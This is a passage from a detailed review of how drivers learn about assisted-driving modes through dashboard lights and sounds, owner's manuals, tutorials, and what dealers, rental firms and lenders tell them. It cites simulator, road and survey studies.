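Lights at the edge of a driver's vision could show the mode without giving the driver anything to read. In one simulator experiment, 32 people, most of them students or former students, drove a 15-minute route three times, switching between manual driving (Level 0), Level 2 and Level 3. The researchers put lights in the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell. The lights were white for manual driving, blue for Level 2 and cyan for Level 3. In Level 2, only two segments of the wheel's upper rim lit up, to suggest where the driver's hands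 should be.

On one drive the lights were steady, on another they also blinked three times to mark a change, and a third drive had no lights. On all three drives, a small screen in the centre of the dashboard showed icons, and short sounds played when the mode changed.

The researchers tested only indirectly whether drivers knew the mode. They texted each driver a riddle during Level 2, when drivers were not supposed to reply, and counted the replies. Ten drivers replied on the drive without lights, seven with blinking lights and five with steady lights. The researchers took this as a sign that steady lights helped, but acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant. Even if five drivers replied without lights but not with steady lights, and nobody did the reverse, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵).

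Most of the drivers who replied said they knew they were breaking a rule but thought the task was easy enough. Their replies therefore measure willingness to break a rule more than awareness of which mode the car was in.

The interviews are more useful for deciding where to put the lights. When asked what they had noticed, 23 people mentioned the steering wheel, 21 the strip below the windscreen and only four the footwell. Drivers found the wheel lights more annoying than the strip. Seven said the difference between blue and cyan was not clear enough. This is a serious weakness because one colour means "supervise" and the other means that the driver may look away.

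Drivers preferred steady lights to blinking lights or none, but the lights made no measurable difference to their workload or trust. Eighteen drivers named the ordinary icons as the most helpful display. The researchers recommend a permanent light below the windscreen and only brief signals in the steering wheel. This is sensible given the complaints, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

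### Messages about what the car will do next

*Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft (Kim, 2024), tested notices that explain the car's next action. In the Level 2 experiment, 22 drivers in a simulator kept their hands on the wheel while other cars merged in front of them. Each drove without a display and with each of four designs that showed nearby traffic on a central screen. Some designs also announced the car's next manoeuvre, and some added sound. The fullest design played a soft wooden tone, then a voice said "merging vehicle detected" and "we are slowing down". The information came four seconds before the other car began to merge.

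The fullest design did best on trust, usefulness and ease of use, but it made almost no difference to braking. Eight drivers braked at some point with every design and in the drive without a display, and eight never braked. Drivers braked only in the most alarming event, when a car merged five metres ahead and the automation braked hard.

All four designs drew drivers' eyes to the screen, and with three of them drivers spent measurably less time looking at the road than with no display. Adding sound made no measurable difference to how long they looked at the screen. When Kim asked drivers how they wanted to be told about the car's manoeuvres, ten chose sound and pictures together, nine sound alone and three pictures alone.

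More trust is not necessarily an improvement, because drivers who trust the automation more might be slower to notice a fault. Kim could not test this, since the automation never failed in this experiment. She also didn't ask the drivers which mode was on.

The Level 3 experiment did measure what drivers understood. Twenty-seven people typed on a tablet in their laps while the simulated car overtook, slowed for a traffic jam, left the motorway and went round a roundabout. The basic display showed only an icon for the automated mode. A second design added a picture and text for each manoeuvre. A third also had a one-second beep, and a fourth replaced the beep with sounds that moved between the loudspeakers to match the car's movement. After each manoeuvre, drivers answered questions about what was happening and what the car would do next.

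Drivers scored higher with either kind of sound than with the basic display for all four manoeuvres, and higher than with silent pictures for all except the roundabout. This may be because silent messages were easy to miss. The 18 drivers with usable gaze recordings looked at the road for only about 5% of the time and at the display for about 4%.

### Silent changes and annoying sounds

In the same experiment, 26 of the 27 drivers found the designs with sound useful. But 15 found the moving sounds annoying, because they lasted too long (13 seconds for the roundabout) or their meaning was unclear. Only one complained about the beep. Kim had earlier tested the moving sounds on 12 other people, who heard them while watching videos and rated them low for annoyance. Makers should therefore be careful about relying on a short trial, particularly since the drivers in the simulator complained after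 only about seven minutes with each design and an owner would hear the sounds for years.

In one experiment, the automation failed without a warning, and participants missed the failure and ended up on the hard shoulder. The AAA Foundation's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* describes a test of two takeover alerts. One gave text and sound together, while the other showed the text "Takeover control" about five seconds before a beep. With the second alert, a driver travelling at 100 km/h who was watching a video and missed the text would cover about 140 metres before hearing the beep.

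Drivers can miss sounds too, as some did in Wilson and colleagues' road study. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that too many signals can mask the important ones. They recommend making each signal distinct and spreading signals across different senses. A vibrating wheel or seat might help, because it doesn't compete with the radio or chimes.

It makes sense to let drivers turn off an annoying chime without switching off lane-keeping assist. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers notice a change when they hear a chime, but only 50 notice when just the icon changes. If 40 of the 100 turn the chime off, 74 still notice (54 of the 60 who kept it and 20 of the 40 who didn't), which is more than the 50 who would notice if the car had never had a chime. But if those 40 can stop the noise only by switching off lane-keeping assist, they lose its protection as well. One drawback of a separate control is that the next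 driver may not know that someone has turned the sound off.

Unnecessary alerts can also be reduced by giving them only when the driver seems inattentive. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports on 27 drivers who covered 354,768 miles on real roads over 14 months with a Level 2 system on. The system monitored the drivers and issued escalating alerts when needed, and the drivers were highly responsive to reminders to pay attention. This is the best evidence here that alerts can keep working over a long period, but it concerns attention, and a driver can look up at the road without learning which mode is on.

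A permanent display avoids the problem of timing. Kim and colleagues argue that the rule about hands should always be visible in Level 2 instead of appearing only in a pop-up. Jalaeian and colleagues prefer permanent displays where conditions are complex and uncertain, and brief messages where they are simple. But drivers may stop noticing something that is always there, and a still picture in an online survey can't show whether they do. Czupi and Shi's brief reminders were associated with better answers, but people answered straight after seeing them. Neither experiment showed the same words permanently to one group and briefly to another, a comparison Czupi and Shi suggest as a next step.

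A permanent icon lets the driver check the mode at any time, and a short sound prompts the driver to check it. Using both seems best for changes that leave the driver with more to do, such as lane centring dropping to stand-by. A change of colour may be enough when the car resumes helping.

### Drivers who have never heard of the function

Most of these results come from people who knew more than someone who has just borrowed a car:

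| Test | What participants knew beforehand | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, pictures | Had used ACC and LKA, and had read that hands stay on the wheel | Comprehension, ease of understanding, trust |
| Czupi and Shi, names and reminders | Had read about the user's role in each kind of driving | Comprehension |
| Kim, Level 2 | Had an introduction and a practice drive | Trust, gaze, braking, preference |
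| Kim, Level 3 | Had an explanation of each design and a practice drive | Comprehension, trust, gaze, preference |
| Ambient lights | Had driven practice laps | Replies to messages, workload, trust, preference |
| Mueller and colleagues, E-Class display | Half had an introduction to the icons | Comprehension |

In Mueller and colleagues' study, the participants who received no introduction were the closest to unprepared drivers, and they had trouble telling when lane centring was inactive. Even they had an advantage over unprepared drivers, because the researchers asked them about lane centring by name.

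Czupi and Shi's reminders appeared when a system came on, which suits functions that the driver starts. Such a reminder would never reach someone whose LKA was already on when they got in, so a message at start-up is more promising for functions that are on by default. It would need to describe the effect in plain words, perhaps "This car may turn the wheel if you drift out of your lane", because the function's name would mean nothing to the people who most need the message. Regular drivers would soon dismiss the message without reading it, so it may work better if the car shows it only when it detects an unfamiliar key or phone.

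To test whether a dashboard message makes drivers aware of automated steering and braking, researchers could lend people cars without explaining these functions, show the message to a random half, and ask everyone after the drive whether the car had steered or braked by itself. They would have to leave the names of the functions out of the invitation and the questions, since mentioning lane keeping assist (LKA) beforehand would give the other half the same information.

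## What manuals say, who reads them and whether instruction works

A dashboard has room for only an icon and a few words, so carmakers put the full explanation of each function in the owner's manual. A manual helps only if it covers what drivers need to know, drivers read and understand it, and the knowledge changes how they drive. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and they know least about whether the knowledge changes how people drive.

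### What nine manuals contain

*Is a flick-through enough?* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Tichon and Briant, 2021) examined the manuals of Australia's best-selling cars of 2018. The researchers started with the top ten but couldn't find a manual for the Mitsubishi Triton online, which left nine. They read the sections on cruise control, which they took to include ACC and anything else that regulates speed, and on blind spot monitoring, which the Toyota Hilux and Corolla did not have.

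They looked for seven themes and recorded whether each section contained them:

| Theme | Cruise control (9 manuals) | Blind spot monitoring (7 manuals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How driving differs with and without the function | 1 (11%) | 2 (29%) |
| Advice to become familiar with the function or manual | 1 (11%) | 2 (29%) |
| Limits on when the function works | 9 (100%) | 6 (86%) |
| Errors the function may make | 9 (100%) | 7 (100%) |
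| Warnings not to let the function replace careful driving | 8 (89%) | 7 (100%) |
| Normal behaviour that may confuse the driver | 9 (100%) | 1 (14%) |
| What to do about a malfunction | 6 (67%) | 6 (86%) |

The manuals almost always covered limits and possible errors, which many owners get wrong in surveys. The Ford Ranger's manual, for example, warns that ordinary cruise control will not brake for a slower vehicle ahead, so drivers must know which cruise control mode they have selected. The manual also warns that ACC will not brake to keep the gap while the driver is overriding it with the accelerator.

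The low numbers in the table are less reliable. The table lists only the Mitsubishi Outlander's manual as warning about confusing behaviour in blind spot monitoring, but the researchers quote such warnings from the manuals of the Mazda 3, Mazda CX-5 and Hyundai i30, which would raise the total from one to four of seven. Their examples of how driving differs with and without a function also come from manuals listed in the table as lacking this theme. The manuals may be more alike than the researchers concluded.

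A "yes" in the table also shows only that the manual mentions the item, perhaps in a single sentence. The researchers did not analyse the sections on LKA or lane centring, so the results may not hold for functions that steer.

The manuals were between 490 and 820 pages long, and the sections on these functions took up between 3 and 14 pages. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues counted an average of 2.4 cross-references to other chapters in the sections on cruise control and 2.9 in those on blind spot monitoring. The Corolla's cruise control section had seven. Someone reading page 170 of chapter 4 in the Mazda CX-5 manual has to turn to page 65 of chapter 7 to find out what a display message means.

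Two or three cross-references in six or seven pages don't seem excessive, and repeating the information would make a long manual longer. Finding the right section may be harder than following the cross-references. A driver who has just felt the steering wheel move by itself needs to know whether to look under LKA, lane centring or emergency steering, and the manual may list each of them under a brand name.

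### One manual for several versions of a car

Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues note that owners receive one manual for all versions of a model sold that year. The AAA Foundation describes the same problem in the United States, where manuals often cover every optional function with the caveat "if equipped".

Such a manual can explain how ACC works without telling owners whether they have it. They may have to check whether their steering wheel has the button shown in the picture. This is harder with LKA, which may have no button of its own. A reader who overlooks the words "if equipped" could wrongly believe the car has a function, as many Dutch owners did with ACC. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which drivers were confused by manuals that were not specific to their version of the car.

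### How hard the text is to read

Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues measured the difficulty of the text with the Gunning Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of long words)

Long words are those with three or more syllables. Here is an invented warning of 25 words:

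*If the camera cannot recognise the lines on the road, steering assistance may automatically deactivate and the driver must then take full control at once.*

Five of the words are long (camera, recognise, assistance, automatically and deactivate), which is 20%. The index is therefore 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, far above the 6 to 8 recommended for a general audience. Splitting the sentence in two would lower the score to about 13. A plainer version scores only 3.6:

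*The car may stop steering where the lines are faint. If it does, you must steer at once.*

The plainer version no longer mentions the camera, though, so a reader wouldn't learn that dirt on the windscreen might have the same effect.

The manuals scored 11.5 on average, with almost no difference between the two groups of functions. All 16 sections scored above 8, and five scored above 12, the researchers' maximum for a wide audience. A score of 11.5 corresponds roughly to finishing secondary school, so the researchers' conclusion that the manuals generally suit a highly educated audience is too strong for most of these sections. But many drivers left school earlier or are reading in a second language.

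Some of the highest scores may be artefacts of how the researchers prepared the text. The end of the Hyundai i30's cruise control section scored 23, compared with 13 for the middle. The researchers removed bullet points before putting the text into an online calculator. If this joined the items of a list into one very long sentence, the score would have risen even though the printed list was easy to read.

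The index also does not account for meaning, a limitation that Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues acknowledge. It counts "camera" as a long word and "stand-by" as a short one, although "camera" is familiar and novices have trouble recognising stand-by on a display. A manual could score 6 and still leave drivers unsure whether the car is steering. To test comprehension, researchers would have to give drivers the text and ask them what it means.

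### Who reads the manual

The AAA Foundation's survey of May 2026 gives recent reading rates for buyers, borrowers and renters who said their car had ACC. The last column below comes from dividing the number who read about ACC by everyone in that group:

| | Said the vehicle had a manual | Read about ACC, among those who said it had a manual | Read about ACC, among everyone in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
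| New-car buyers | 97% | 51% | 49% |
| Used-car buyers | 89% | 48% | 43% |
| Borrowers | 59% | 28% | 16% |
| Renters | 47% | 20% | 9% |

(The first column also includes people whose vehicles had lane centring but not ACC.)

The rates for borrowers and renters fall so far in the last column because many of them did not know whether the car had a manual. Only 59% of borrowers said there was one, and 28% of those had read about ACC in it, which is about 16% of all borrowers. For renters, 20% of 47% is about 9%. Few said that the car had no manual (6% of borrowers and 11% of renters), while 35% of borrowers and 41% of renters weren't sure. Someone who isn't sure has probably not read about ACC in the manual, so the last column is the better guide to how many people have. The renters' rate is based on only 24 people who read about ACC.

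Results for lane centring were similar. Among those who said there was a manual, 46% of new-car buyers, 47% of used-car buyers, 26% of borrowers and 17% of renters had read about the function.

Even these rates are probably too high, because they leave out people who didn't know their car had ACC. Respondents may also have counted a quick glance as reading.

Drivers were reading only parts of their manuals before most of these functions existed. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Mehlenbacher, Wogalter and Laughery, in which 41% of respondents had not read the manual for the car they drove most. Of those who had, only 5.2% had read 90% or more of it. In a study by Leonard and Karnes (2000), 6.8% of 221 people said they had read their manual and 6.3% said they had read none of it. Presumably most of the others had read parts. The questions differ too much to tell whether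 drivers now read more or less than they used to.

Putting the information online doesn't necessarily attract more readers. At the end of a survey that took most people about 19 minutes, the AAA Foundation offered 3,582 people a link to a free lesson of about five minutes on driver assistance. Only 11% opened it, and 4% looked at any of the information, though many were probably tired by then.

The survey also tested four messages, assigned at random, to see which would persuade people to open the lesson. Of those who got a plain thank-you, 14% opened it, compared with 10% for a message about safety, 11% for one about new technology and 6% for one telling people how many questions they had answered correctly. Perhaps a poor score discouraged people, or a good one convinced them that they knew enough.

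Among people who knew little, those who were confident opened the lesson more often (14%) than those who were unsure (9%). Overconfident drivers may therefore be easier to reach than expected, at least when someone offers them a lesson.

Most buyers who try to learn about adaptive cruise control (ACC) do so by driving with it. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a study by Carney and others (2022) in which drivers' understanding improved over their first six months with such systems but remained below that of drivers who had received brief formal instruction.

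### A manual compared with an interactive tutorial

In experiments, researchers can make sure that people actually read the manual. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, did this with a simulated car that offered both Level 2 and Level 3. One group received only general information, another read an owner's manual, and a third worked through an interactive tutorial with questions. Everyone then switched between modes while an experimenter rated their performance from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help):

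| Switch | General information | Manual | Tutorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From unassisted driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| From unassisted driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| From Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| From Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Both the manual and the tutorial helped people turn on Level 2. The manual helped more with going straight to Level 3, and the tutorial helped more with moving up to it from Level 2. Neither helped people switch from Level 3 down to Level 2, where the driver has to start supervising again.

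The manual and the tutorial also taught people the rules. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Level 3 works only below a certain speed was about 4.0 with general information, 6.3 with the manual and 6.1 with the tutorial. The groups were very small. The confidence limits mostly fall in steps of one-eighth, which suggests about eight people per group, so the differences between the manual and the tutorial could easily change if the study were repeated.

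In a later, larger simulator study with 80 people and three kinds of instruction, *What and how to tell beforehand*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2020) again found that instruction gave people more accurate mental models. The kind of instruction affected how well people operated the system at first, but not how satisfied they were with the displays and controls.

These experiments mainly tested whether people could operate the controls. A manual may be less useful for teaching drivers to judge when they need to intervene, which is a different skill. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one by Boelhouwer and others (2019) in which information based on owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over from a Level 2 system.

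### Better test scores, but not clearly better driving

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 drivers. In the first, everyone watched a video, based partly on the owner's manual, about ACC, LKA and a Level 2 system. One group saw only the video, a second also learned about problems such as trusting the system too much, and a third got feedback on their answers to a knowledge test.

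All three groups improved. On the ACC questions, the average score rose from 70% to 82% with the basic video, from 75% to 86% with the extra material about drivers, and from 62% to 91% with feedback. But the feedback group had received the correct answers to the first test, and the second test repeated the same questions, so some of that group's larger gain may come from remembering the answers.

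The drivers then used the functions in a simulator and had to switch them off wherever they thought a limit applied. They made the right decision about 70% of the time, and the type of training made no clear difference. Scores varied much more between situations. In heavy traffic, 98% made the right decision about ACC. Only 43% did so in a dark tunnel, and only 48% switched off LKA where the lane lines had faded, even though the drivers had watched a video about these limits shortly before.

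The second experiment compared videos with lessons in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Lessons in the car raised knowledge scores more than videos did, but again no type of training led to clearly better decisions in the simulator.

This doesn't prove that training has no effect on driving. Everyone who drove in the simulator had received some training, so Zhang and colleagues could compare types of training with each other but not with no training. Their measure of a right decision is also debatable. In the first experiment, the functions kept working normally in the tunnel and on the road with faded lines, yet they counted a driver who left ACC on and watched the road carefully as wrong. Many people would call that sensible driving.

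### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

In her doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), DeGuzman tested a proposal she had made with Donmez, her supervisor, to teach drivers about their responsibility instead of giving them a list of the systems' limits. She made a training video for each approach.

In an online study, people judged clips filmed from a car and answered questions before and after watching one of two videos. The videos had similar effects on most measures, and the differences suggested drawbacks to teaching limits. In interviews, some people who had never used automated steering and speed systems seemed less interested in using them after learning about their limits. Lower interest isn't necessarily bad for safety, but it gives carmakers and dealers a reason to avoid such training.

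The simulator study is more informative because it measured what drivers did. Drivers had a distracting task, and the simulated car reminded them to look at the road. Those who had watched the video about responsibility were less likely to look away for three seconds or more, and they took over sooner when a conflict with other traffic seemed likely. The video about limits brought no such benefit. At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in three seconds, so fewer long glances could matter a great deal.

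This is some of the best evidence that a short lesson can change behaviour as well as test scores. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. Drivers taught about overtrust and inattention kept a steadier position in their lane than those given feedback on their answers. Both results come from simulators, and neither shows whether the change in behaviour lasts.

Drivers still need to know a few of the system's limits, such as its trouble with stationary vehicles. But DeGuzman's results suggest that a carmaker with only a minute of a driver's attention should use most of it to explain the driver's role.

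Wording matters too. In the experiment with 90 drivers mentioned earlier, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety described the same partially automated system under two names, with different information for each. What people are told before a drive can therefore give them a false impression that the drive doesn't correct.

*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), the journal article on this work, also covers how people received the training. According to Zhang and colleagues' review, drivers who learned in the car used the system better than those who received a manual or a video.

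### Lessons inside the car

If few people look for instruction, the car could offer it. Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether drivers would accept it. They invited 61 people with little or no experience of Level 2 systems to try a car they described as an electric prototype. It was a Ford Mustang Mach-E with its badges covered. The drivers had to use its Level 2 system on a 107-mile route in Virginia, mostly on a motorway. The researchers mentioned that training was available but didn't tell anyone to use it.

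Every driver found a three-page flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty drivers could also watch a video while parked, and 31 could use an interactive tutorial while driving. At chosen points on the route, a voice suggested that this might be a good time to learn about the system, and the driver could accept or decline by pressing a large button on a screen. The tutorial's six spoken messages took about three minutes altogether.

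| Training | Drivers who said they used it |
| --- | --- |
| Interactive tutorial | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| Video | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Flip-book | 34 of 61 (56%) |

According to the recordings, 23 of the 31 drivers listened to all six messages, and 16 of them did so in one go at the first prompt. They appeared attentive about three-quarters of the time.

These drivers were in a study and had to use an unfamiliar system, so they had more reason to learn than someone driving to work. The tutorial also reminded them that it existed, which the flip-book could not do, and that is probably the main lesson for carmakers. On the way out, drivers with the tutorial had the Level 2 system on 74% of the time, compared with 55% for those with the video. This higher use is good for safety only if they also supervised the system well, and Greatbatch and colleagues did not test what the drivers had learned.

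Teaching people while they drive can also distract them. The researchers chose straight stretches of road with no merging vehicles, where they expected light traffic. A production car would have to find suitable moments for teaching by itself.

*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* describes a prototype tutor that teaches drivers about their car's automated functions. It introduces a function while the person drives unaided on a quiet road, then lets them try it and gives immediate feedback. Later, it reminds them of a limit when a relevant situation comes up. It teaches rare situations through similar, common ones, which could help with functions that may not act for years. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* describes a similar tutorial for cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, given during the first automated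 drive. Thirty-two people tried it in a simulator.

A conversational manual, which answers questions in ordinary language, could save drivers from having to find the right section. A driver could ask why the wheel had just moved without knowing the term "lane keeping assist" (LKA). To give a useful answer, the system would need to know which functions the car has and which of them had just acted. Otherwise, it could only repeat the manual's "if equipped" descriptions, which don't tell drivers whether their own car has the function. Drivers who have never noticed anything to ask about would still need a tutorial that starts by itself.

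### What manuals are good for

Manuals still have advantages. They have room for details that would not fit on a dashboard, such as the speeds at which a function works or how to clean its sensors. They give instructions for a specific model, whereas a public campaign can only describe ACC in general. They also usually stay with the car when it is sold, and 89% of used-car buyers said they had a manual. Carmakers need manuals too, because regulators require them to give drivers certain information and a written warning may help them in court. That may partly explain why the Ford Ranger's manual has 18 warning labels in eight pages on cruise control.

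People also learn from manuals when they read them, as the 2019 simulator experiment showed. A driver doesn't have to read 600 pages to benefit. Greatbatch and colleagues cite research in which owners sensibly consulted the manual when they needed it instead of reading it through.

But drivers can only look something up once they realise they have a question, and with hidden automation they may never realise it. They might discover the function by reading the whole manual, which hardly anyone does, and even then they might not learn whether their own car has it.

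Low readership also limits what better writing can achieve. If 16 of every 100 people who borrow cars with ACC read about it in the manual, even a perfect manual could teach only those 16. If 87 used a spoken tutorial, as in the Virginia study, and only a third of them learned anything from it, that would still be 29 people. In ordinary life, uptake might be half as high, which would reduce the number to about 15. A mediocre tutorial could therefore teach about as many borrowers as a perfect manual, and a good one could teach many more. Improving the manual is more worthwhile for new-car buyers, about half of whom read about ACC in it.

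The AAA Foundation recommends that carmakers also provide a short guide to the functions on each car, based on the factory's record of its equipment. The guide would list each function with a brief explanation of what it does and doesn't do, its limits, instructions for turning it on and off, and the relevant section of the manual. It would stay in the car for borrowers and later owners. No one has shown that such a guide would improve driving, but drivers could use it to see which functions their car has.

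## What sellers, rental firms and lenders tell the next driver

Few borrowers and renters read the manual, so most depend on what someone tells them before they drive off. The maker of a new car informs the dealer, who may inform the buyer. The buyer may later lend the car to a relative or sell it to a stranger. At each step, people can pass on only what they remember, and they often don't mention the conditions in which a function stops working.

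### What dealers know

*How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) surveyed drivers and car sellers across the Netherlands. Almost 40% of the sellers had received too little or no information about the driver-assistance systems in the cars they sold. According to The Next Web's *ADAS tech remains a blind spot for independent car sellers* (2020), the figure was 59% among independent dealers but less than 9% among dealers tied to a manufacturer. Independent dealers often had to ask other dealers, wholesalers or the maker, so their information could be outdated or inconsistent.

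Independent dealers matter most to used-car buyers. In the AAA Foundation's survey of May 2026, 94% of new-car buyers went to a dealership for the car's own make, compared with 43% of used-car buyers. Another 19% of used-car buyers went to a different make's dealership, 19% to a business that sells only used cars, and 7% to the previous owner.

In a 2025 survey of British drivers by the technology firm DG Cities, 40% said they had received too little information about these functions when they bought their car. Auto Express' *Drivers baffled by in-car safety assistance systems* reports that the firm also investigated dealerships and found sales staff who lacked knowledge, some of whom exaggerated what the functions could do. Exaggerating may do more harm than saying nothing, because a buyer who has been told nothing has no particular reason to trust the car.

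For Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens*, a reporter then posed as a buyer at four new-car dealers and a used-car supermarket, and had a better experience overall. The Volkswagen dealer explained correctly that the functions only assist the driver, and the Mini dealer gave a detailed account. But the Vauxhall salesperson could not explain how lane centring differs from lane keeping assistance (LKA). The supermarket salesperson did not know the term ADAS, but found the car's main functions on its feature list. Five visits are too few to show how common such gaps are. The supermarket visit suggests that a salesperson with a good list can tell buyers which functions a car has without knowing how they work.

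Uhlving and Blom (2025) found in *What kind of information do car buyers receive about driver assistance systems?* that dealers in Norway commonly go through the functions with customers, most thoroughly when they deliver the car. Buyers can then press the buttons in their own car. But the owner of a used-car dealership told Autocar that customers have too much else to absorb at delivery. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers when they would like the information, allowing more than one answer, 66% chose before a test drive and 67% during the purchase.

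### What buyers remember hearing

The AAA Foundation's survey has the most detailed results on what happens after a car leaves the dealer. Researchers at the University of Iowa ran it on the online platform Prolific in August and September 2025. They screened 12,127 people, and 3,927 of those who were eligible agreed to take part. They then removed 254 who said they were not familiar with functions they had earlier reported using and 207 who failed an attention check, which left 3,466 respondents.

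To qualify, people had to report driving a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC), LKA or lane centring in the past three months. They also had to have helped buy or lease a car in the past five years, or to have driven one from outside their household in the past three months.

In all, 2,267 people answered questions about a car they had bought, 1,177 of them new and 1,090 used. Those who said the car had ACC or lane centring reported what the seller had told them about it:

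| What the seller did | ACC, new | ACC, used | Lane centring, new | Lane centring, used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the function | 66% | 52% | 59% | 43% |
| Gave a positive opinion of it | 47% | 36% | 41% | 34% |
| Described its purpose | 41% | 27% | 39% | 29% |
| Explained how to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% | 22% | 15% |
| Explained the conditions it needs | 15% | 9% | 14% | 7% |
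| Explained when it might not work as expected | 12% | 6% | 10% | 7% |

Buyers were about four times as likely to remember the seller praising lane centring as explaining when it might not work. This could leave them with more trust in the function but no better idea of when to take over. DeGuzman and Donmez found that owners of cars with adaptive cruise control who had asked staff for information trusted the system more than those who hadn't, though people who already liked it may have been more likely to ask.

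Some sellers may have explained more than buyers remembered, since some purchases were almost five years old. Only 213 used-car buyers said the seller had mentioned lane centring, but 256 said the seller had told them the car had it, so at least 43 gave contradictory answers. They may have been thinking of a specification sheet or an advertisement.

Boelhouwer and colleagues found similar gaps among Dutch buyers, almost a quarter of whom had received no information about the functions in the car they bought. According to the AAA Foundation's account of the study, the figure was 14% for new cars and more than a third for used ones. Of the buyers who did get information, only 9% could try the functions before taking the car home, or about 7% of all buyers. The information mainly covered basic operation and left out the functions' limits, according to The Next Web.

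Salespeople may not teach buyers much about these functions. The AAA Foundation describes a survey by Lubkowski, Lewis and colleagues (2021) of 223 owners who worked for one American company. Three-quarters said a dealership had trained them to use the functions, but only a sixth of those called the training formal. The others got an informal overview without much detail. People with formal training rated it as more valuable and accurate, and their salespeople as more knowledgeable. But only about 28 people (a sixth of three-quarters of 223) had formal training, and buyers can rate an explanation highly even when it is wrong.

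Drivers may not want dealers to teach them more. Before their road study in Virginia, Greatbatch and colleagues held four focus groups with owners of cars with partial automation. The owners disliked the idea of a live demonstration by dealership staff, partly because it would lengthen an already long visit. In the AAA Foundation's survey, a class run by a dealer or rental company was the least popular way to learn.

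### Used-car buyers scored no worse

New-car buyers heard more from sellers than used-car buyers did, but their understanding of the functions was not measurably better. In the AAA Foundation's survey, new-car buyers scored 64.7% on 16 true-or-false statements about ACC, and used-car buyers scored 65.1%. On 12 statements about lane centring, the scores were 66.8% and 67.2%.

Both groups did poorly, since guessing every answer would score about 50%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 65% means they knew about 30% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly.

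New-car buyers may have received too little extra information to make a difference. Only six more in every 100 remembered the seller explaining when ACC might not work (12% compared with 6%). Even if those six had answered every ACC statement correctly as a result, the group's average would have risen by only about two points (6% of the 35 points between the average and a perfect score).

The survey may also have hidden a real difference, because it asked people about the car they had bought only if they said it had at least one driver-assistance function. Used-car buyers who hadn't noticed any of their car's functions would have been left out of the comparison.

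IIHS avoided this problem by choosing owners of models with the functions as standard, and it did find a difference. For example, 77% of new-car buyers could accurately describe lane departure warning, compared with 66% of used-car buyers. Describing a function from memory is also harder than judging whether a statement about it is true. So used-car buyers may be less likely to know which functions they have, but those who do know may understand them about as well as new-car buyers.

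IIHS also found that used-car buyers were more likely than new-car buyers to say the salesperson had discussed the functions at length or demonstrated them on a test drive. It suggests that the information from used-car sellers may not have been very useful, but buyers who knew little may also have asked for more help. In the AAA Foundation's survey, new-car buyers reported more demonstrations. The two surveys covered different cars and different people, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The group that reported more demonstrations did not clearly understand the functions better in either survey.

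### Borrowed and rented cars

The AAA Foundation also asked people about the last car they had driven from outside their household. The answers below come from 909 people who had borrowed a car from a friend or a relative who lived elsewhere, and 379 who had rented one:

| | ACC, borrowers | ACC, renters | Lane centring, borrowers | Lane centring, renters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said the car had it | 73% | 69% | 56% | 56% |
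| Were not sure | 16% | 23% | 24% | 33% |
| Heard about it from someone* | 40% | 19% | 37% | 18% |
| Used it* | 64% | 78% | 65% | 77% |

(*Among those who said the car had the function.)

Renters were more likely than borrowers to use the functions but only about half as likely to have heard about them from someone. For every 100 renters who said their car had ACC, 78 used it and 19 had heard about it from someone, so at least 59 used it without anyone having mentioned it. The equivalent figure for borrowers was at least 24. Many of these people probably knew ACC from their own car, but it may behave differently from the ACC in the car they rented or borrowed, for example when the driver brakes.

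The conversations were also short. About 10% of the borrowers who said their car had ACC, and about 2% of the renters, had talked about it with someone for five minutes or longer. Most renters who had heard anything about it said it was mentioned only briefly.

Renters may need the information more than borrowers do. Two-thirds of the rented cars were from model year 2024 or later, compared with about a fifth of the borrowed ones. Renters also tended to keep the car longer and often used it on holiday, possibly on unfamiliar roads. A friend who lends a car usually knows both the car and the borrower, but the AAA Foundation points out that rental staff may not know which functions a particular car has.

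Owners who lend a car may not know its limits either. About 10% of new-car buyers remembered a seller explaining when lane centring might not work, and 37% of borrowers heard about lane centring from someone. If owners knew only what sellers had told them, and always passed it on when they mentioned lane centring, about four in 100 borrowers would hear about its limits (0.10 × 0.37). Owners also learn by driving, so the real figure could be higher, but they may well tell a borrower that the car "helps with the steering" without mentioning the limits.

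The survey understates how many people drive a borrowed or rented car without knowing what it can do. It put these questions only to people who said the car had at least one of seven driver-assistance functions, so it left out renters who had noticed none of them or were unsure about all seven. Of the 379 renters who answered, 125 (33%) were unsure about lane centring. If, for example, the survey had also excluded 100 renters whose cars had lane centring but who recognised none of the seven functions, including them would raise the share who didn't know to 225 of 479, or 47%.

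### The other driver at home

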